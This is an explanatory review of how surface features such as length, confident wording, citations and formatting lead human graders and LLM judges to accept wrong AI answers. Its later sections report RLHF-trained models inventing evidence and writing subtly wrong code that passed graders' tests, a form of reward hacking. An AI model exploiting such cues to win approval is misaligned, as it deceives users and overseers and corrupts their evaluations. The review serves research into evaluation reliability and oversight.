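# Surface features that make incorrect AI answers convincing to evaluators

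## What counts as a convincing wrong answer, and how is it measured?

A convincing wrong answer is an incorrect answer that an evaluator accepts as correct. The evaluator can be a person, such as a crowdworker, student or expert, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted or trained to grade answers. Both sometimes respond to features that have no bearing on whether an answer is right, such as confident wording, length, citations and jargon. Researchers want to know which features have this effect, how large it is, and which evaluators are most susceptible.

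The verdicts matter partly because developers use them to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. This model of human preferences acts as the reward function (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023), and developers adjust the first model until its answers score highly. Because this training rewards whatever raters approve of, it favours citations as well as correctness if raters tend to pass wrong answers that come with citations. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

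Benchmark scores also depend on evaluators' verdicts, because free-text answers to test questions usually need a reader to mark them, and that reader is now often an LLM judge. Organisations also use LLM judges on live work, including code review, content moderation and compliance review (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Accuracy*). Anyone who decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer is an evaluator too, usually without a known correct answer to compare it with.

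### When a cue is worth following

A surface feature is a property of an answer's presentation that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. It becomes a cue when an evaluator treats it as evidence of correctness. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts correctness in a given set of answers.

Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers are right, and that citations appear on 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, an answer with citations is then right 87.5% of the time, and an answer without them about 54% of the time, so a grader short of time has good reason to look for citations. Now suppose the chatbot changes and puts citations on 60% of its wrong answers too. An answer is now right 70% of the time with or without citations, so they are no longer a valid cue. A grader who still trusts them will accept more wrong answers than before.

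Psychologists have developed this argument most fully for processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement, which makes the statement seem truer. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, participants read claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a screen, in stronger or weaker contrast to the background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they judged the hard-to-read claims true about half the time and the easy-to-read ones more often, whether or not the claims were true. Repetition and rhyme also make statements seem truer.

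Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are nevertheless justified in using fluency, provided that most of the statements they meet are true. Their basic calculation assumes that true and false statements become equally fluent with repetition:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})} = P(\text{true})$$

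Taken alone, this is a fairly weak defence, because fluency adds nothing to the base rate. Someone who believed every familiar statement would do just as well. Their stronger argument is that truth and fluency should be correlated in ordinary life. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any single false one.

People can also unlearn the habit of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. In a 2007 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Unkelbach trained one group on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards, the group judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. But participants knew which training statements were true, while chatbot users often never find out which answers were wrong, so they have little evidence that a cue has stopped working.

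Complex prose may have stopped working as a cue to quality in academic writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among recent preprints without signs of LLM assistance, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. The data are observational, publication is only a proxy for quality, and the method for detecting LLM use relied on abstracts and was imperfect. Still, the finding fits the obvious explanation that polished prose no longer takes effort or skill to produce.

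Whether a surface feature is a valid sign of correctness depends on the set of answers being graded. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers in a widely used hallucination benchmark averaged 11.2 words and right ones 2.3, so a grader who treated length as a sign of correctness would do very badly there.

### Why people fall back on cues

A grader can check an answer by redoing the calculation, opening the cited papers or running the code, or can take less effort and go by how the answer reads and where it seems to come from. Psychologists call the careful route systematic or analytic processing and the quick one heuristic processing. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) applies the heuristic-systematic model to people judging LLM hallucinations. Under the model's "sufficiency principle", people process more carefully when their confidence falls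 far short of what they want. This suggests that a wrong answer might escape checking altogether if fluent prose or a respectable-looking source gives the reader enough confidence at the start.

The results of one experiment roughly match what this account predicts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions while they could see an LLM's answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, and the wrong answers to these questions seem to have looked more plausible than the right ones. When the LLM's answer came without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer, and spent less time on it (0.89 minutes against 1.05). The researchers attribute the preference for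 wrong answers to their choice of questions and do not expect it to hold generally.

Outside the laboratory, double-checking an AI tool's answers can take up the time the tool saved, as Axios pointed out in May 2026 (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*). All of this applies to human evaluators. LLM judges respond to many of the same cues, but there's no particular reason to think they do so to save effort.

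### Sensitivity and criterion

The most direct measure of the problem is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct. Researchers also need the hit rate, the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, because an evaluator could cut its false positive rate to zero by rejecting everything.

Signal detection theory, long a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into a pair of more informative numbers. It treats an evaluator as forming some impression of how correct each answer looks. Right answers look better on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap, and the evaluator accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. If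 H is the hit rate, F the false positive rate, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then the usual equal-variance estimates, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

An evaluator with a d′ of zero can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The value of c is negative for lenient evaluators and positive for strict ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same framework for people who oversee AI systems in high-risk settings.

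Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Someone then adds a cue, such as a paragraph of confident explanation, to every answer, and the grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Before the change, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.40) = −0.253, so d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −½(0.842 − 0.253) = −0.294. After it, z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.55) = 0.126, so d′ = 1.156 and c = −0.704.

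| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 55% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Criterion c | −0.29 | −0.70 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 70% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the answers are right | 78% | 85.5% |

Sensitivity (d′) changes by only 0.06. A study with 100 right and 100 wrong answers couldn't distinguish that from noise, because the standard error on each d′ would be around 0.19. The criterion shifts considerably, so the cue made the grader more lenient but left it about as able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

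A grader who has become too lenient might need only a warning or a stricter marking scheme, whereas one with low sensitivity needs more knowledge, more time or better tools. Training can also raise sensitivity, at least in a related task. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that a training session raised analysts' sensitivity (d′) by 0.36, with no significant shift in their criterion (c).

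Leniency isn't always a mistake, because the best criterion depends on how many answers are right and how bad each kind of error is. If 90% of answers are right, the example's criterion of −0.29 is best for a grader who considers accepting a wrong answer about 6.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A criterion of −0.70 is best when the ratio is about 4. So the cue made the grader behave as though accepting a wrong answer had become less serious relative to rejecting a right one, though the stakes hadn't changed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

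Differences in method make some results hard to compare across studies. Chen and colleagues count rejecting a flawed answer as a hit, which reverses the sign of c, so their negative values mean strictness. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates both rates only from cases where a person's first judgment disagreed with the AI's, so they aren't comparable with acceptance rates over all answers. Sensitivity also depends on how researchers choose their questions, which is why the acceptance rates in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* work out to a d′ of about −0.33, worse than guessing.

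### What overall accuracy misses

In the last row of the table, the cue raises the grader's accuracy from 78% to 85.5%, even though the grader accepts more than half of all wrong answers. Right answers are more common in this set, so the extra right answers accepted outnumber the extra wrong ones. At these acceptance rates, the cue improves accuracy whenever more than 60% of the answers are right. As models get better, more answer sets will meet that condition.

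In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

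Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted less of the valid feedback (83.8%) than any other model. These rates give a d′ of about 1.07 and a c of −0.45. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would have practically the same d′ but a c of −1.21. By this calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than such a judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. These models are now old, and the study covered a single task. Smaller and somewhat newer judges also lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were acceptances of wrong answers. People seem to lean the same way. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants correctly assessed 71% to 81% of an LLM's right answers but only 25% to 54% of its wrong ones, depending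 on length.

Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while a surface feature changes an evaluator's behaviour. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 multimodal models to judge answers to questions about pictures, with and without a plausible explanation. Explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more right answers. The mean criterion moved about 0.4 towards acceptance, with no clear change in d′. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

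A change in accuracy also doesn't show whether judges have become more inclined to accept answers or to reject them. Chen and colleagues gave five LLM judges restaurant recommendations together with increasingly elaborate accounts of how an assistant had checked them. Pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the judges rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% instead of 39%. They still caught at least 99% of the flawed ones, probably because they were always shown the evidence against them. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed, and three open-weight models accounted for most of the shift.

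One common remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers an evaluator accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing LLM judges because a judge can't raise its score by always picking the more common class. But an evaluator that accepts every answer and one that flips a coin both get 50%, so Cai and colleagues report the two rates separately.

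A lenient judge inflates the scores of the models it grades. If a model's true accuracy is θ, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of its answers that a judge will mark correct as, in the notation above,

$$p = \theta H + (1-\theta)F$$

For a model that is right half the time, the grader in the example would report 60% accuracy without the cue and 72.5% with it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct this bias by estimating the judge's two rates and solving for the true accuracy θ. The rates must be measured on answers with the same surface features as the ones under test. If an analyst measured the grader on plain answers (80% and 40%) and applied the correction to answers with the cue, the estimate would be (0.725 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40), or about 81%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 72.5%.

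## How can an experiment separate how an answer is written from whether it is right?

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and pays no attention to length. If 90% of a chatbot's long answers are right but only 50% of its short ones, the grader will accept 76% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones. This gap arises only because more of the long answers are right, but someone who saw only the acceptance rates might conclude that the grader favours length. Real data could easily contain a gap like this, because a model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is probably also right more often.

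Looking only at wrong answers doesn't fully separate presentation from correctness, because some errors are easier to catch than others. A long wrong answer may contain one slip in an otherwise sound argument, while a short one may be wrong from start to finish. Researchers therefore try to control presentation themselves, or adjust for it statistically if they can't.

| Design | What researchers do | What can still mislead them |
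|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Write versions of an answer with chosen errors and styles | The versions also differ in how much they say |
| Rewriting | Have a model change one attribute of an existing answer | The model changes other things, sometimes including the claim |
| Added cue | Attach a cue to a wrong answer and leave the rest alone | The cue might help right answers just as much |
| Factorial | Put right and wrong answers into every style | Answers in the same style can still differ, for example in length |
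| Statistical control | Adjust existing votes for measured features | Unmeasured quality may go together with style |

### Planting errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. They varied the factual errors, the length (about 100 or 50 words) and the quality of the English, and corrected answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

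| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, long, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The two LLM judges did not, but they preferred long answers with minor errors to short correct ones, and they rated bad grammar as worse than major factual errors.

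This doesn't quite show that length hid the errors. A 50-word answer contains less information than a 100-word one, and the instructions to the LLM judges included helpfulness and level of detail as criteria. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, the short correct answers scored 1158 and the long ones with minor errors 993, which reverses the earlier order. So GPT-4's preference for the flawed answers came at least partly from the question it was given. Crowdworkers hardly noticed errors even when asked only about accuracy. Short correct answers scored 963, and short answers with major errors scored 955. Both LLM judges are now very old, but any study that asks which answer is "better" still mixes accuracy with other qualities, such as level of detail.

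### Rewriting one attribute

Controlled rewriting starts from an existing answer and has a language model change one attribute, such as tone or length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out how to measure the effect properly. (This is David Reber, not the psychologist who studied fluency.) They tested reward models. If R is the score that a model gives, Y(1) an answer with the attribute, Y(0) the same answer without it, and X the question, the quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

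$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\,[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Comparing each original with its rewrite can give a biased estimate of this effect, because rewriters change more than they are asked to. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the answers with the attribute happen to contain more typos, the corrections will distort the estimate.

Reber and colleagues instead rewrite every answer twice and compare the two rewrites, so that both texts carry the rewriter's traces. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that sets the attribute to w, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent. Leaving out the question for brevity, the estimate from answer i is

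$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

and the mean of these differences over all answers estimates the ATE.

To test the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter shouldn't affect its score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Judging by this rewrite alone, beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near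 zero.

Double rewriting greatly changed the measured effects for real reward models of the time, including FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. Length, for example, had a much smaller effect than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the attribute. The first assumption fails if the rewriter changes the content along with the attribute. When asked to make a positive text negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't. The score from ArmoRM, another reward model, fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and the second rewrite brought it back to 0.109. The method would count the 0.070 difference between the two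 rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the rewriter also reversed the claim.

Shifts in certainty are harder to spot. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort the certainty of scientific findings when paraphrasing them or adapting them for a journal. Participants saw the human and model versions side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged which expressed the claim more confidently. A similar check would be useful in any study that relies on rewriting.

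A preference for the rewritten answers isn't necessarily a bias either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the RATE rewriting protocol to build pairs of answers, for example with more or less jargon at roughly equal length, and measures how often a reward model's preference differs from that of most human raters. This shows where the model's preferences differ from people's, but people can also prefer wrong answers.

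Rewriting answers can also suggest that style isn't causing a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that an LLM judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them as badly as before, and gave exactly the right mark to only 2.8%. Because the sample included only solutions the judge had misgraded, some improvement was likely by chance alone.

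### Adding a cue

A simpler experiment adds something to a wrong answer and changes nothing else. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, an increase of 0.19 points, while the error had lowered the score by only 0.01.

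An experiment like this can show that a cue raises the false positive rate, but not that the evaluator has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The cue might also make the evaluator more likely to accept right answers, as the explanations did in Cai and colleagues' study.

To hold correctness fixed, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows a judge the same factual answer twice, once plain and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and asks which is more faithful. But the two versions always appear in the same order, so a judge that favours one position would seem to be responding to the bullet. The measured effect also depends on the length of the answer that carries the bullet.

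In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned towards the first answer in each pair and the experts towards the second, so an experiment needs to show every pair in both orders. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) points out that this isn't enough if the calls always run in the same sequence, because the judge's behaviour may drift during the experiment or one call may affect the next. Its replication also balances the sequence of calls.

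### Crossing correctness with style

A factorial design gives every style to both right and wrong answers, so researchers can estimate the effects of correctness and style separately. Liu and colleagues built *RM-Bench* this way. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, each in three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the Markdown, and the concise version by summarising the plain one.

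This gives nine comparisons per question. Both answers have the same style in three of them, and accuracy on these is called "normal". The right answer has the more elaborate style in another three ("easy"), and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the last three ("hard"). A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three groups, and guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
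|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, older preference data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

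The best overall scorer of 2024 did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. By July 2025, the gap between easy and hard cases had shrunk to 4 points for the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), but it was still more than 35 points for the smallest. The weakness also persists in models trained on older preference data, such as the Gemma-based model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

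SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so it may be biased toward concise answers. "Hard" is therefore hard only for a judge biased toward detail and formatting, and a high score on it could come from a bias toward brevity.

The same-style comparisons are not perfectly matched either. In the chat questions, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while detailed right answers average 351. A judge that favours longer answers would therefore lose some accuracy even in the "normal" comparisons. The maths answers are almost equal in length.

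### Adjusting votes for style

Some of the largest collections of human verdicts come from leaderboards, where researchers don't control the answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the equation:

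$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)}}$$

Here z is a list of style differences between the two answers, and γ holds the weight of each. The features are length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For length, the difference is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

before normalisation, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. A logistic regression then estimates β and γ together. It can separate them because the length gap varies from vote to vote, even between the same two models.

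Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always longer by one normalised unit. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 leaves 0.156, or a win rate of about 54%. If the gap were two units, the adjusted win rate would be about 48%, and B would rank above A.

Markdown lists had a weight of 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included, so most of their apparent effect was due to length. With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first.

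These adjusted rankings don't necessarily measure quality more accurately. If longer answers win partly because they contain better reasoning, the regression credits some of that advantage to length instead of the model. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The votes also record overall preference, with no check on whether either answer was right.

The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emoji and the emotional tone of answers, though Arena noted that the analysis was still observational. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard stopped using style control by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the model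 on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

### Tests that reward reading the surface

The same confounds affect the benchmarks that researchers use to test evaluators. In September 2026 Namjoo and colleagues audited TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 790 questions, many about common misconceptions, each paired with a true and a false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifier had no access to the questions, yet it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the negation count,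 its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation is a natural cue because true answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something, but a judge could exploit it without knowing any facts.

Some benchmarks leak much more. The researchers measured leakage by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5. TruthfulQA scored 0.715, and HaluEval QA, the hallucination benchmark whose wrong answers are much longer than its right ones, scored 0.973. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA and inherits the flaw. On such a test, a judge that just favored shorter answers would appear to detect hallucinations very well. Two older benchmarks, BoolQ and PIQA, leaked almost nothing.

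To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pair that most reinforced the classifier's shortcuts, refitted the classifier, and repeated this until its AUC was at most 0.53. They then put back any pairs that didn't raise the AUC above that limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was 52.2% accurate. The pruned set ranked 14 open-weight models in much the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915).

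They also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. Truth classifiers built on nine small language and embedding models often misjudged these pairs after training on the full TruthfulQA. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% after training on the pruned set. Pruning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on these pairs, but made no significant difference to any of them on naturally written pairs.

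An audit can only find leaks in the features it measures. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, the preferred answers to maths problems often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer". An audit that only counts negations, hedges and words could easily miss this difference.

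## Does training a model for approval make its wrong answers more convincing?

Since RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, it could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that human graders accepted far more wrong answers from a model after it had gone through RLHF. They called this "unintended sophistry" because nobody had set out to train the model to mislead. A later review of their code disputes how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF.

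### The experiment

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

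The researchers used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small and now old. They first trained each model to imitate existing answers, and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
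- For programming, a simple rule that gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming rule imitated what graders did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly matching the correlation between graders (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

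Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded the reading answers. They had the passage but only three minutes per question. Reading 5,000 tokens properly would take around 15 minutes, so they could do little more than skim or search for the relevant part. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students graded the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped 10 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 programmers during their training, for reasons such as low accuracy, blind agreement, cheating and carelessness.

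Graders did not know which version of a model had written an answer, and never saw the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that the answer was right, and confidence above 50% counted as accepting it. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
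| Graders' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The researchers calculated the false positive rates using only questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Each comparison included about 100 such questions. With one verdict per answer, the standard error on each increase would be roughly 7 points, so even the smallest increase, 18.3 points on programs, is unlikely to be due to chance.

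Did the graders just become more lenient? The table allows a rough check. Let S be the share of answers accepted, E the graders' error rate and θ the share of answers that are right. As shares of all answers,

$$\text{right and accepted} = \frac{S - E + \theta}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong and accepted} = \frac{S + E - \theta}{2}$$

If θ stayed constant, RLHF on programming tasks raised the share of accepted wrong answers by about 14 points and left the share of accepted right answers unchanged. On reading tasks, RLHF with the general reward raised accepted wrong answers by about 8 points and accepted right answers by 1 point. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 11 points and accepted right answers fell by 5. If graders had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more right answers too, so these figures suggest that they became worse at telling right answers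 from wrong ones.

The graders also tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading graders under the two rewards, and for 90% of the programming graders, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively.

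After the model was trained with RLHF, graders on the reading task more often accepted its wrong answers with 100% confidence, while graders on the programming task mostly chose 75%. The payment scheme discouraged graders from choosing "unsure", so these percentages aren't reliable as probabilities.

### What changed in the answers

Wen and colleagues read the answers alongside the graders' written reasons to see what had persuaded people. On the reading questions, they noticed several changes:

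- **Evidence.** Both versions of the model invented evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One wrong answer written after RLHF, to a question about open-access journals, included made-up figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies. The grader agreed with it and cited the statistics. The trained model was also better at picking out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.
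- **Consistency.** Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it was more likely to argue for the same option throughout.
- **Fallacies.** Errors of causal reasoning became subtler, in arguments that seemed coherent overall.

After RLHF, wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so graders found them harder to follow and relied more on running tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that graders looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In several examples, wrong programs passed all three to five of the grader's own tests, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. One such program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for its problem. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised and the grader could easily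 find the error.

The programming reward largely explains this. The model received the full reward for passing two easy tests, so training did not reward it for getting the difficult cases right. Passing a test is also some evidence, though weak, that a program works, so it isn't only a matter of presentation. Since readability and test results changed together, experiments that vary readability alone are better evidence of its effect.

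The same limitation applies to the reading answers. Wen and colleagues did no controlled rewriting, so their examples can't show how much each feature contributed.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness, and tested it on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, while the share of answers that graders accepted rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Graders on the reading task often chose "unsure", probably because this training did not reward good explanations. Graders on the programming task became more confident and better calibrated. Wen and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the original rewards were flawed.

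The misleading programs were also hard to detect automatically. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to flag wrong programs, but it did little better than chance. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems optimised on user feedback. But they argue that bugs in the original experiment made it a poor test of standard RLHF and probably inflated the effect.

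They had planned to build on the work. Using its code, they reproduced the training result for reading with the general reward model: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before reinforcement learning answered B 88.5% of the time.

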